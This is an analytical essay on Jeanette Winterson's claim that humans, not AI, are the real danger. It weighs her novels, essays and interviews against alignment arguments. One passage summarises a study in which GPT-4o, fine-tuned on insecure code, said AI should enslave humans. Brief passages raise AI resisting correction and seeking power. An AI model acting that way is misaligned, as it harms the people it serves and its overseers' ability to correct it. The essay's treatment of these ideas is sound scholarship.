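# Jeanette Winterson's view that humans, not AI, are the real danger

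## Who is Jeanette Winterson, and what has she said about the danger of AI?

Jeanette Winterson is an English novelist who has written about artificial intelligence (AI) in her fiction since 2007 and, since 2021, in a book of essays and in articles and talks. In most of that work, she attributes the danger of AI to the people who build, own and use it. She told The Irish Times in December 2023, "I am not afraid of technology: I am afraid of humans." Some AI researchers think this view leaves out the larger danger, which comes from the machines themselves.

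Winterson gave the interview a few days before a lecture on T. S. Eliot in Dublin, and a good part of it is about poetry. On AI she began with tools. Humans are "tool-using animals", she said, AI is a highly sophisticated tool, and it is useless to think of computers as "us versus them" when people will have to co-operate with them. What troubled her more than AI was the question of who controls it. She described "such a small, secretive group of people", who release only the information they want to release, so that the public hears the story that suits them. She wanted artists and everyone else to join in, and to move the conversation "away from the tech bros and into the mainstream". (Tech bros are the brash, mostly male founders and programmers of the technology industry.)

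Her remark about being afraid of humans comes straight after that demand and begins with "Because", so it is a reason for letting more people into the conversation and only loosely a forecast of what machines will do. Other remarks in the same interview don't fit easily with it. She advised people to use AI "while it is in our control", and added that nobody knows how long that will last. She thought AI would probably become sentient in some way, and said that people were making, or about to make, "not just a useful tool" but a nonbiological life form. If AI is a tool, it makes sense to look for the person using it. That is harder with a life form that may slip out of human control, and Winterson moves between the two descriptions without acknowledging the change. She came closer to acknowledging it in Penguin's *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson*, an undated podcast, where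 she said that all AI is a tool "at present" but could become something very different, since people grow attached to anything that talks back to them and AI might one day develop a kind of consciousness.

### The terms of the argument

Anders Sandberg (2017), in *Humanity on the Edge of Extinction*, a talk for a general audience, defines existential risks as those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term flourishing. An existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

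Some researchers fear AI itself because nobody knows how to guarantee that a system much more capable than people will pursue the goals its makers intended. A system with the wrong goals could have reason to resist correction. On this view, the danger would remain even if the people in charge were decent and careful.

Winterson uses some of this vocabulary, though more loosely. She treats "artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence" as a single thing that is surely coming next. The New Statesman (2021) reported in its review of her essays that she pictures AGI as autonomous entities that set their own goals, make their own decisions, and can make cheese on toast while chatting about the garden. The toast is a joke, but she offers the part about setting their own goals as a plain description of what is coming, and it is very close to what worries the researchers.

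### How a novelist came to write about AI

Winterson was born in Manchester in 1959 and grew up in Lancashire with adoptive parents who belonged to a Pentecostal church. Ash's *Jeanette Winterson wants more life* recounts that her mother trained her to be a missionary. Winterson left home at 16, read English at Oxford, and made her name in 1985 with *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit*, a novel drawn from her childhood. She lost her faith long ago, but she thinks her upbringing still shapes how she sees AI. In a public conversation in Sydney in 2025, transcribed in UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh read her a line by Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own. Vinge thought the singularity would push humankind from centre stage and contradict our deepest notions of being. Winterson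 disagreed, and said her religious upbringing was probably the reason, since in that tradition the body was never the final answer and this world was never home. Someone who learned as a child that humanity is only passing through may well be less alarmed than most people by talk of its replacement.

Winterson has given two accounts of how her interest in AI began. *More Life Into a Time Without Boundaries*, an extract from the introduction to her essays, dates it to 2009, when she read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, an optimistic book about superintelligent machines and humans who outgrow their biology. She read it twice, once for the sense and once for the detail, and then followed the subject every week in *New Scientist*, *Wired* and the financial press. But when Walsh asked what first drew her to AI, she named Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. The two accounts are compatible,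 but neither quite explains why her first novel to deal with AI came out two years before she read Kurzweil.

Winterson first explored what AI might do to human life in *The Stone Gods* (2007), a science fiction novel in four parts, each of which ends in death.

*Frankissstein* (2019) moves between Mary Shelley, writing *Frankenstein* by Lake Geneva in 1816, and Britain at the time of Brexit. In the modern story, a transgender doctor, Ry Shelley, falls in with Victor Stein, a professor who gives public talks about AI and privately runs dubious experiments. According to The Booker Prizes' *Seven Booker Prize-nominated novels that explore AI*, Winterson wrote the novel out of concern that people no longer know "how we got here".

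*12 Bytes* (2021) is a collection of twelve essays by Jeanette Winterson that approach AI through the Industrial Revolution, religion, myth and the forgotten women of computing. Her publisher later reissued it with a new chapter. In the introduction to Penguin's 2023 paperback edition, Winterson says she has the modest aim of reaching readers who imagine they are not much interested in AI. Ash reads the book as supporting the technology on the condition that people handle it with compassion and give up their usual taste for violence and domination. Ash also thinks this becomes less likely with every technological leap.

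### Frankenstein as a message in a bottle

Winterson first read *Frankenstein* at 20, alone in a hut by the sea. She told Devers (2019), in *Weird science*, that its bleakness had frightened her because its characters could not use their cleverness to do any "lasting good". She traces her long-held fear of humans to the book.

Winterson later came to read *Frankenstein* as "a message in a bottle", sent two centuries ago and only now understood. Earlier readers could take it for a Gothic tale or an argument about education. She said in Sydney that our generation is the first able to read it as a kind of prophecy, because we are building a creature from the zeros and ones of code, much as Victor Frankenstein built his from body parts taken from the charnel house.

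The Irish Times interviewer paraphrased Winterson as saying that the problem in Frankenstein was society's response to the monster, not the monster itself. In Sydney she blamed Victor Frankenstein more than society. She called him "a deadbeat dad" who gives his creature no clothes, name or education and then runs away, so it is no wonder that the creature comes after him and murders everybody. She also asked Victor "what values?", a jab at people who speak of aligning a new kind of mind with our values.

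Winterson told the audience, incorrectly, that Shelley's creature cannot read or write. In the novel, he learns to speak and read by spying on a family of cottagers, and he reads *Paradise Lost*. He turns to murder after the cottagers and everyone else he approaches drive him away. The novel therefore supports the version in The Irish Times better than the one about schooling. In both versions the creature kills people, and explaining why he became dangerous, as Winterson does, does little to protect his victims.

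### What she has said since *12 Bytes*

- November 2021, radio interview: in Marketplace's *What is artificial intelligence doing to human relationships?* (2021), an American business programme, she said she would not want to live inside the Internet of Things, the web of everyday devices that gather and send data.
- February 2022, newspaper interview: she told Cripps (2022), in *Jeanette Winterson*, that the biggest threat to everyone was climate change, ahead of Brexit or Covid, and that she would love to upload her brain to a computer. (By 2025 she had decided she was too old.)
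- August 2022, recorded talk: Winterson (2022), in *Is humanity smart enough to survive itself?*, a TED talk released that month as a podcast, puts the question of its title to the audience and looks forward to a melding of human and machine intelligence.
- October 2023, essay: Winterson, in *The Future of Us*, wrote for the programme of *Free Your Mind*, a stage version of the film *The Matrix* in Manchester, that our best chance is to work with AI.
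- December 2023, newspaper interview: she told The Irish Times that she was afraid of humans.
- May 2024, lecture: King's College London (2024) announced her as a keynote speaker at its AI festival, on why AI needs the arts.
- March 2025, newspaper article: Winterson (2025), in *OpenAI's short story is beautiful*, explained in the Guardian that she thinks of AI as "alternative intelligence", a different kind of mind.
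- May 2025, public conversation: Sydney Writers’ Festival's *The Art and Science of AI* (2025) is the podcast of her evening with Walsh, at which she complained of a "rather secretive cabal" running AI development.
- November 2025, book: *One Aladdin Two Lamps*, her most recent, mixes memoir and essay around the *One Thousand and One Nights*.

The essay, the article and the book deserve the most weight because Winterson wrote them and could revise them, while much of the rest is improvised talk. When Ash reached for her notes on stage in Oxford in 2023, Winterson told her she didn't need them, and some of the answers that followed had no visible connection to the questions. She also plays for laughs. When Walsh asked why she was so optimistic, she replied that she was mentally ill. When she said "We can't control it" that evening, she meant the arrival of the technology, which she said was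 not going to go away, though the line could be mistaken for a claim that machines are escaping human control. She went straight on to ask how the public might influence the technology instead.

*One Aladdin Two Lamps* has the same target, at least in the passages that reviewers quote. In one of the tales, three travellers find a City of Brass with its streets full of corpses. Lawford (2025), in *Jeanette Winterson’s thousand and one yawns*, complains that Winterson insists on explaining the image, telling the reader that this is a story about climate breakdown, AI, crypto, arrogance, greed and Big Tech. She lists AI there among several human follies and doesn't separately discuss what it might do by itself. Publishers Weekly's *One Aladdin Two Lamps* quotes her phrase for social media, "weapons of mass distraction", another complaint about what companies do to their users. Woodward, in *One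 Aladdin Two Lamps*, describes the whole book as an attempt to buy time before the tech bros finish us off, but that is the reviewer's way of putting it.

### Killer robots

Two reviewers of Winterson's *12 Bytes* come close to dismissing killer robots on her behalf. In *The AI future looks positively rosy*, Poole (2021) asks whether a superintelligent machine will try to destroy us all and answers, "Winterson doesn't think so." This is his summary of the book, and he does not quote her saying it. Kavenna, in *Literary Review*, wonders whether we have all watched too many *Terminator* films, but the question is Kavenna's own. Winterson does not mention those films in the Irish Times interview or the Sydney conversation.

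Winterson discusses a murderous machine in her programme essay for *Free Your Mind*. In the *Matrix* films, intelligent machines have enslaved humanity inside a simulated world, and a program called Agent Smith hunts down people who resist. She points out that other programs in the films work alongside humans, and she considers these far more advanced than Smith. She reads the story as showing that peaceful collaboration needs "an advancement of mind". She writes that "the dystopias we fear are amplifications of our own behaviour", and asks how people can teach their machines to give up domination while still dividing the world into winners and the wiped-out.

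Winterson does not dismiss the dystopias. An amplified version of human behaviour could be much worse than the original, and her question about teaching assumes that a machine might learn to dominate. Towards the end of the essay she says that removing humans would solve most of the planet's present problems, and adds, "Don't blame the machines if they do just that." She immediately says that this need not happen, because people can change the story. But she accepts that machines might get rid of us, and objects to holding them responsible for it.

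## Why does she say the danger lies in people?

Winterson blames people rather than machines because she thinks the machines' faults begin with us. Between 2019 and 2025 she made four claims to support this, any of which could be false without undermining the others. She says that machines copy human prejudice, that a few rich owners decide what the machines are for, that greed and sexism shape the products, and that people would go on killing each other and wrecking the planet even if AI didn't exist.

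### Machines copy us

In her programme essay for *Free Your Mind*, Winterson writes that machine intelligence reflects "who and what we are" on a larger scale. As evidence, she says that algorithms that learned from our data assumed a world of "straight white dudes". She saw this bias in health care, recruitment, social security screening and police profiling of "risks".

Engineers train recruitment software on the records of everyone a firm has hired, so that it can identify what those people had in common. If the managers mostly hired men, the program will favour applicants who resemble those men, though nobody programmed it to. Winterson says that bias also gets in through "the goals we set for the machines". Two welfare offices could feed the same records into their software and treat the same family in opposite ways, if one wanted to cut spending and the other wanted to find people who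 had missed out on benefits.

Winterson writes that "there is no inherent bias in a machine". She had sounded harsher in 2019 in *Jeanette Winterson and Mark O'Connell on the Future of Humanity*, a written exchange with O'Connell, a journalist, about people who hope to outgrow the human body. There she calls machine learning "misogynist, racist, sexist" and says the worst of it is that we learn to think of machines as objective. The two remarks are consistent enough, since the machine's prejudice comes from people. But a manager who would challenge that prejudice in a colleague may let it pass when a computer produces it.

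Winterson also blames people when chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. Engineers call this hallucination, but in her Sydney conversation with Toby Walsh she proposed "machinesplaining", joking that men programmed the chatbots and men will say anything rather than admit ignorance. According to the UNSW Sydney transcript, Walsh agreed that people were responsible. He said the programs work with probabilities and could indicate how uncertain their answers are, but the companies chose to make them sound confident.

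The claim holds up well for the harms on her list, because all of those systems sort people using records of how other people behaved. It doesn't follow that every danger from a machine must come from its makers' vices, though Winterson comes close to assuming so when she describes the dystopias we fear as amplifications of our own behaviour.

### The rich and the rest

Winterson was already worried in 2019 about the "small, secretive group" that she described to The Irish Times. ArtsJournal's *Jeanette Winterson Is Worried About AI* (2019) reproduces her reply, from a Guardian piece, to people who say that everyone benefits from technology in time. She said that by then the technology will have changed and "the rich will control it completely", and that the world is moving too fast for "the trickle-down effect". Her objection is about timing, since poorer people usually get an invention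 once it is cheap and familiar, and may only ever get the old version if it keeps changing.

Allington's *Freewheeling Futures* quotes what she wrote about Amazon, Google and Facebook in *12 Bytes*: "This isn't wealth creation; it is wealth extraction." Part of what they extract is personal data. Stubbings's *The internet of things* quotes her complaint that people have willingly signed up to "levels of surveillance dictators could only dream about" in the name of "sharing". She described to Cripps a fully smart house, where the fridge locks itself if you eat too much and companies can know everything you do, and called surveillance "the dark side of AI".

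Winterson had suggested that even experts like Walsh no longer knew what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was up to. Walsh thought she was exaggerating the secrecy and was only "a little bit" worried. He said that about 10,000 people have a doctorate in AI and still exchange ideas, and that he could recreate ChatGPT himself if he had Altman's billions. His answer corrects her talk of a cabal, but the need for billions supports what she says about the rich.

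Griffith Review's *Age of the tech empires* (2026) reports that by September 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had spent more on AI that year than the US federal government had on education, jobs and social services combined. The comparison is a little less startling given that state and local governments pay for most American schooling, but hardly anyone else could afford to compete at that scale.

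But several companies publish models that anyone can download, run and alter. The best of these models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. A university or small firm that uses one doesn't depend on Altman's goodwill, but it still depends on somebody's. The download doesn't include the means to build the next model, the largest models need expensive hardware to run, and a company that publishes its models this year can stop next year. Winterson is largely right about who can build the most capable systems. She was wrong that the rich would control the technology completely. If she meant that ordinary people would have to wait years to use it, she was wrong about that too, since Walsh remarked in Sydney that a new language model can find a billion customers overnight. It is much less clear whether the money will spread as fast as the product.

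### What she takes from the Industrial Revolution

Winterson's model for how the money goes astray is the Lancashire cotton trade. She grew up among what was left of it, and in the introduction to *12 Bytes* she says the first vast cotton factories there "changed life on earth for everyone". In Sydney she described what happens when somebody invents a machine that does the work of eight men. The owner puts seven of them out of work, pays the eighth half his wages, and then wonders why everybody is starving and wants to smash the machine. The Luddites, textile workers who feared for their living, smashed machines, and in 1812 Parliament made this a hanging offence. Lord Byron opposed the law. Winterson described the Manchester of the period as a place where ten people lived in a basement with no running water and a pig in the backyard, and where average life expectancy was 30 years, a figure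 lowered by the deaths of small children.

The same machine could have had a different effect. If it did the work of eight men, all eight could have kept their jobs and each worked an hour and a half a day instead of twelve. The mill owners chose instead to employ fewer people for the same long hours at a lower rate, and they kept the savings. Doctorow (2022) makes this argument at more length in *Science Fiction is a Luddite Literature*. He writes that a Martian watching through a telescope couldn't tell you why the gains should go to the owners and not to the workers.

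This is good evidence that owners decide, but weaker evidence that humans are wicked. A mill owner who kept all eight men on full pay might have lost his customers to a rival who didn't, so a kind owner had less freedom than the story suggests. Winterson pointed out that the twelve-hour factory day "didn't set out to be cruel". Farm workers already kept such hours, but the repetition of factory work made them unbearable. By her account, then, some of the misery came from keeping farm hours in factories.

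Walsh reminded her that the Industrial Revolution also produced the weekend, which he called a gift and she preferred to call hard-won. He thought people would have to join together to demand their share again, this time with less than the fifty-odd years their ancestors had to adjust. Winterson replied that this was difficult while most people were shut out of the conversation. Her own suggestions that evening were a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and a society that would "share the goodies".

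### "Hot for a Bot"

Winterson's most detailed example of a product that carries its makers' attitudes is the sex robot, the subject of her essay "Hot for a Bot" in *12 Bytes*. Devanny (2026), in *Radical and Regressive*, reads the essay alongside Winterson's novels. Winterson says that sex dolls are old, but that companies now sell them as alternatives to sex workers, to a relationship with a woman, and eventually to women themselves. She objects most to the dolls' obedience. "A love doll can't say no", so a man can always be sure of the outcome, which she calls dangerous. Stubbings mentions other dolls that are programmed to resist so that, in Winterson's words, "her owner can simulate rape", but these dolls are still obeying the customer who paid for that resistance.

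Winterson also gives the arguments for sex robots, which might make the sex industry safer, ease the constraints of monogamy, and save happy couples who would otherwise part for lack of sex. But she sees three problems: money, power and gender roles. Men keep the money and the power, and the female robots they have designed are like no woman alive. She concludes that the business has less to do with new technology than with "backward-looking sexism and gender-stereotyping".

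Winterson is open to attachment to machines in general. Allington notes that she looks forward to helper bots and pet bots and is scathing only about sex dolls, which she calls "comic-book femalettes". She told O'Connell that a relationship with a non-biological being would be interesting and that she was "up for that", but that a sex doll was a copy of a human "with none of the problems of actually relating". She also wondered whether the dolls might be a social service after all, and whether she was just "an old-fashioned feminist".

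Winterson makes the same complaint in her novel *The Stone Gods*. Spike, a robot, is the most advanced member of a space crew, and she has also had to provide sex for the male astronauts. When the narrator asks why such a sophisticated machine needs to look like a film star, Spike answers that her makers thought she would be good for the boys on the mission. Devanny takes this to show the limits of technology, "or at the very least, those who are in control of it". In *Frankissstein*, Winterson has Victor Stein give a questioner the hopeful reply that AI "need not replicate outmoded gender prejudices".

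It would take research, not just Winterson's unease, to show how much a doll changes the way its owner treats real women. But her claim about greed and sexism requires only that the sexism existed before the robot, and the catalogue is fairly convincing evidence that it did. Stubbings reports that one doll comes with a choice of 42 nipple colours. The example is narrow, though, because a product made by men for men with a particular fantasy will show that fantasy more plainly than a translation program or a weather forecast would.

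### War and climate, with or without AI

When Walsh asked Winterson why she was so optimistic, part of her answer was that if "we took away all the tech and all the AI", people would still murder each other and wreck the place. In her Guardian article of March 2025, she writes that human thinking is getting us nowhere fast, "except towards extinction, via planetary collapse or global ...". In the *Free Your Mind* essay, she compares us to hostile chimps, when we might have been community-minded bonobos.

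The people she has in mind are often men. In a Guardian interview quoted in the blog post *The bits of the story we need*, she says that "the male push" is to discard the planet, with all the boys going off into space. In the same passage, she says that love is also about "cleaning up your mess". She had told O'Connell that she was bothered by how many clever, wealthy men cared more about getting to Mars than about repairing the Earth.

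In her 2022 TED talk, Winterson asks whether we are "smart enough to survive how smart we are". People are smart enough to invent almost anything, but she doubts that they have the judgement to live with the results. She put it more strongly in CCCB Lab's *I believe in human beings*, an interview for a cultural centre in Barcelona, where she said that "every invention of ours ends up being used in the worst possible way". She also said that she was an optimist by nature and that humans always come out on top at the last minute.

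Winterson's "every invention" is too strong. Walsh offered her the washing machine, which he considered a net gain for the planet, and she said she could live without it. The imaginary world without computers has a more serious weakness, because it shows only that AI is not the cause of war or climate change, and hardly anyone thinks it is. It leaves open how much AI could add to either. If people really do put each invention to its worst use, a powerful invention ought to frighten Winterson more than a weak one.

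### Who are "humans"?

The political theorist John Keane thinks Winterson blames the wrong culprit, or at least far too large a group. In *A Dozen More Bytes*, a lecture he gave in Spain, Keane (2025) calls *12 Bytes* "daringly fresh" and shares her dislike of corporate manipulation. But he objects to her claim that, in the end, "the evil is in our hearts". He says citizens should fear an economy in which companies harvest their data with the backing of states. He calls "humans" an empty signifier and argues that powerful states and corporations such as Google and Alibaba, not humans in general, govern the development of AI.

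Keane also rejects Winterson's remark that there is no need to fear technology because "it's how we use it that matters". Following the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, he argues that tools change their users. Mobile phones altered how people remember, travel and keep in touch, and nobody chose most of those changes. If he is right, a society can't first become wise and then pick up its tools, because the tools are already changing it.

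Winterson has criticized corporations elsewhere, which contradicts the charge that she lets them off. "We really can't leave this stuff to socially stunted white boys and corporate greed", she told O'Connell, six years before Keane's lecture. She said the free market "makes some people richer", and that with technology the result could become dystopian very quickly. "We need regulation", she went on, "and most of all we need reflection." In Sydney she complained that governments had failed for years to legislate against big tech. Stubbings reads *12 Bytes* as arguing that we will repeat the mistakes of the past without the political will to make fair laws.

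Keane's criticism of Winterson is stronger on accountability. He says she writes that it matters but leaves the procedures "altogether fuzzy". She wants regulation without saying who should regulate what, and she wants reflection more than regulation. Publishers Weekly quotes her demand in *12 Bytes* that the people "invited to the table" include more women, more people of colour and more people with a background in the humanities, but this would leave those doing the inviting in charge. Keane wants voters and parliaments to take up the ownership and taxation of automated machines, shorter working hours and a basic income, an idea Winterson also supports.

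Allington compares *12 Bytes* with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which traces the industry to a lake of toxic black mud beside a mine in Inner Mongolia. Crawford argues that AI systems are built mainly to benefit the states, institutions and corporations they serve. Allington rightly finds the two books complementary, but a reader who wanted to change something would get more help from Crawford, because a legislature can tax a company or close a mine but has no comparable way to deal with the evil in our hearts.

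Keane complains that Winterson is "strangely silent" about the arms race in machines that choose and attack their own targets, and her remarks on control don't answer him. He says at least 55 governments are developing such weapons, which are potentially cheap to mass-produce and could become the Kalashnikovs of the future. In Sydney, Winterson mentioned Gaza and Ukraine to show how little our values deserve copying, but she said nothing about the AI that armies were using there. Keane reports that Israel has used a system called Habsora, "The Gospel", to help choose targets in Gaza and to predict how many civilians would die. Autonomous weapons would partly support her argument, since governments order them and soldiers send them out. But if a weapon picks its own target, nobody is deciding at the moment it kills, so "how we use it" no longer covers everything that matters.

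## Why does she expect a machine intelligence to behave better than people?

Winterson thinks a machine might behave better than people because it would lack much of what makes people behave badly. It would belong to no tribe or church and have no use for money. She calls this kind of mind "alternative intelligence", a name she proposed in *12 Bytes*. She explained the name again in a March 2025 Guardian article, where she welcomed AI's otherness as something the human race needs.

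### A different name for AI

The American computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s. In Penguin's extract from her introduction, Winterson writes that "alternative" is perhaps more accurate, and adds, "And we need alternatives." She doesn't say what is inaccurate about "artificial", but the word suggests an imitation, as in artificial flowers, and she doesn't want an imitation of human intelligence. However, she uses "alternative" to mean both a mind that differs from ours and a way out of war and climate breakdown. A mind can be very different from ours, as a wasp's is, without offering a way out of either.

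Winterson expects more of AI because she thinks our troubles come from a habit of separation. She writes that people rank themselves against each other and above the rest of nature, and that as a result the planet is in peril and humans will fight each other "for every last resource". A mind outside those rankings would presumably have no position to defend. She also points out that a neuron fires about 200 times a second, while a computer processor runs through billions of cycles. That speed is an advantage, but we can't infer from it what the machine would use it for.

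John Keane finds the new name unconvincing because Winterson never defines "intelligence". Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, Keane lists several kinds, including gifts for words, numbers, music and understanding the natural world. He adds the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions can be intelligent, as when women discussing their anger at how men treat them at work are also reasoning about self-respect. The definition matters to Winterson's argument. In Sydney she called people "diabolically clever", and she usually complains that we lack the judgement to match. If she means cleverness, we already have more than we can handle, and if she means something closer to wisdom, she needs to explain where the machine will get it.

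In Sydney she contrasted her term with "autonomous intelligence", which she said was the choice of Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark is much warier of autonomy than that suggests. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an account of a talk in Lisbon, he counts autonomy as one of AI's three "superpowers", along with skill in a particular field and generality (the ability to work across many fields). He favours tools that have only one or two of the three, because people can control them. He also wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists can show that it is safe and the public accepts it. Knott's seminar slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*, record him as saying that we can do the useful things with "tool AI" and that AGI would be "game over".

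Winterson's alternative would need much of the autonomy that worries Tegmark, because a machine that only did what people told it to would carry out the same human decisions faster.

The meaning of her term "alternative intelligence" has also shifted. TEDxTallinn's description of her TED talk uses it for what forms when human and machine intelligence meld. That is a different hope, since a partly human mind could have human failings.

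### "What values?"

Winterson made her fullest case in the conversation with Toby Walsh, which Sydney Writers' Festival lists for 21 May 2025. According to UNSW Sydney's transcript, she said that AI has no skin colour, sex or gender, though we insist on giving it a gender. She added that it "doesn't believe in a sky god" and that nobody can bribe it with yachts, land, power, girls or cocaine. She thought this was why people panic and say we must align it with our values. She pointed to the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and asked, "what values?" She later said "never mind aligning AI with our values" and proposed bringing AI in "to do it a bit differently".

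She is right that a machine can't want cocaine, but a lack of greed wouldn't make it kind, and somebody could still bribe its owner. Some researchers also argue that a capable system would have reason to seek power whatever its goals. If they are right, it could be dangerous even with no interest in yachts.

In her question, Winterson also conflates what people do with what they approve of. The wars are examples of what people do, and nobody working on alignment proposes to teach machines to behave that way. Winterson herself condemns the wars by human standards. She wants compassion, peace and a fair division of wealth, and she would need those same standards to judge whether the machine's way of doing things was better than ours.

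Walsh didn't press her on any of this. When she suggested that AI need not be "an agent of control and constriction", he agreed and went back to Mary Shelley and Lord Byron. He disagreed with her later about what machines lack, saying that a computer will never fall in love, lose a loved one or have to contemplate its own death. Winterson answered that there might be other ways of experiencing "sublime emotions", and that we don't yet know.

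They argued longest about suffering. Winterson had praised a short story by an OpenAI model in the Guardian, which surprised Walsh, and he read her the musician Nick Cave's attack on ChatGPT's imitations of his songs. Cave argued that songs come out of suffering and "data doesn't suffer". Winterson called this fair but wrong. She thought ChatGPT's writing was mostly banal, like an endless Spice Girls song, but the story had structure, and she would have been happy to work on it with a student. She also rejected the idea that a mind must suffer to be authentic. Myths everywhere describe a time before suffering, she said, and small children who haven't suffered are a beautiful thing. When Walsh asked what great art had ever come out of contentment, she replied only that suffering is "all we know now".

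Her answer is more persuasive as a defence of happy children than as a prediction about machines. A mind that has never suffered may be free of bitterness, but it may also be slow to see why hurting somebody matters. Winterson came close to this worry when she blamed Descartes for splitting the thinking mind from everything else. Once love had been pushed aside, she said, people no longer had the compassion to deal with the damage done by their inventions, such as the factory system. Yet she had already said that AI can simulate emotion but can't feel it, because it has no limbic system (the part of the brain most involved in emotion). If thinking without feeling caused the problem, it is odd to look for help from something that, by her own account, thinks but doesn't feel.

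### Leaving the body behind

Winterson's larger hope is that people will themselves become something else. In Keane's reading of *12 Bytes*, Winterson argues that no technology can cure human stupidity and greed, so people should "begin to seek a trans-human, and eventually a post-human future". A transhuman is a person altered by technology, while a post-human mind no longer depends on a human body. In Sydney she said that perhaps humans "haven't finished evolving" and that AI is our next chance. She thinks we will destroy ourselves if we don't take it. She was one of twelve contributors to *‘It is a beast that needs to be tamed’* (2023), a Guardian feature by Evaristo, Winterson and colleagues. Its title is a poor match for her hope, because people tame animals that they intend to stay in charge of.

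Winterson's introduction partly explains why losing the body would improve behaviour. She says that most people are fixated on "space without boundaries", and her examples are land-grabs, colonisation and rich men's space programmes. She thinks computing offers more time. A mind that didn't eat or die would have less reason to seize a neighbour's field. In *Jeanette Winterson’s vision of the future of AI is messianic*, the New Statesman's review of the essays, Thomas-Corr (2021) reports that Winterson expects AGI to resemble a Buddhist in its lack of interest in possessions. "Rather than looking for 'thingness', AGI will look for relatedness," Winterson writes, and she hopes that it will help us to end suffering.

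But a mind without a body still needs a computer. Keane points out that data centres consume huge amounts of water and electricity, so a post-human population could have plenty to fight over. Uploading a person's mind to a machine wouldn't remove that person's faults either. In Penguin's podcast, Winterson imagines uploaded people returning to earth as an eagle, a greyhound or a seal, free of the confinement that humans have always hated. She conceded to Walsh that an upload would be "very partial", because so much of what we understand comes through the body, but she gave no reason to think that it would leave out greed.

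Both critics find Winterson's vision of the future religious. Keane calls the post-human future a secular version of the Rapture, when some Christians believe Jesus will gather up the saved. He counters it with a line from Samuel Beckett's *Endgame*, "you're on Earth, there's no cure for that", and adds that the bodies of 8.14 billion people are not going anywhere, least of all to Mars. Thomas-Corr says that when Winterson's scepticism fades, the book reads like a sermon urging us to surrender to a higher power.

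Winterson knows that her view sounds religious. Thomas-Corr quotes her saying that she is "fascinated and horrified in equal measure" by the likeness between AI enthusiasm and old-time religion. To explain the likeness, she wondered in Sydney whether we have been "telling the story backwards", and religions were early attempts to describe a state that technology will eventually bring about. Her Pentecostal childhood doesn't refute this idea, since a belief can have a religious origin and still be true. But religions have promised so many things that almost any future would match one of them, so the match is very weak evidence that this future is coming or that it would be good.

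### If machines copy us, why would they be better?

Winterson's hope is hard to reconcile with her other main claim, that machines copy human prejudice. In Sydney she said that people are "trained on data" too, by their families, schools and reading, but that a human life can be "radically interrupted", as when a nun falls in love with a gardener. She thought that people, unlike machines, make astonishing leaps between unconnected things when they run out of data. If so, people are a likelier source of alternatives than machines, which makes her hope even harder to justify. AI systems have since found proofs that no mathematician had thought of, so she probably underestimated their capacity for leaps, but the ability to find new proofs isn't a sign of better morals.

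Winterson's remark in the *Free Your Mind* essay that a machine has no inherent bias offers the best way to reconcile the two claims. She adds that, as we teach language models to "think", we must ask what the thinking is for. A man's appetite for status may be too deep in him to remove, but a machine's faults, on her account, come from outside, so different owners could remove them by giving it better records to learn from and better goals. On this reading, the systems we have copy people, but we might build others that offer the alternative.

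Research on language models supports part of this. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or the place of humanity. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and in some it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the hostility did not appear, although the code was just as flawed.

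Winterson could take encouragement from the second result, because a more innocent purpose was enough to keep the model's character from changing. The first result is worse for her, because an engineer who searched those 6,000 examples for sexism, racism or talk of conquest would have found none, yet the model still learned something much broader than bad coding. Better data would have to be more than free of visible human vices, and it isn't clear that anyone knows how to recognise it in advance.

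Training a model towards better goals doesn't always remove its faults either. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that developers had already trained to avoid prejudice. They adapted a test that psychologists use on people who sincerely deny being prejudiced. They had the models pair words, for example by matching men's and women's names with words about careers or the home, instead of asking for their opinions. The models were fair mostly when asked directly, and the pairings showed widespread bias on race, gender, religion and health, across 21 stereotypes.

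Neither experiment shows that the faults are permanent, and both tested language models, whereas Winterson's hopes are for AGI. Thomas-Corr complained in a 2021 review that Winterson blurred the two. Thomas-Corr's view of AI as a "relatively mundane" technology, good only at a narrow selection of tasks, has dated badly, but the complaint is still fair, because Winterson draws her evidence of prejudice from existing machines and her evidence of wisdom from one that doesn't exist.

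The reconciliation also brings back alignment, which Winterson wanted to discard, since a large part of alignment is choosing a machine's data and goals so that it behaves well. Whoever chooses them has to decide what counts as behaving well, so Winterson needs to answer the question "What values?" Her remarks about sharing and compassion begin to answer it, but she would also need owners willing to act on her answer. Thomas-Corr thinks that Winterson's own examples of greedy and unethical technology firms "cast serious doubt on her own thesis". This objection is harder to meet, because for now those firms choose the data and the goals.

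## Does her view answer the argument that AI itself could be the danger?

Better owners of AI would not reassure the researchers who fear the technology itself. Bostrom set out much of their argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

### Clever machines with foolish goals

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, begins by warning readers not to imagine machines as people. If we could map every possible mind, he writes, all the human ones would sit in a small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are almost identical. A machine needn't share what evolution gave them both, such as a fear of injury or a concern for reputation. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like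 values.

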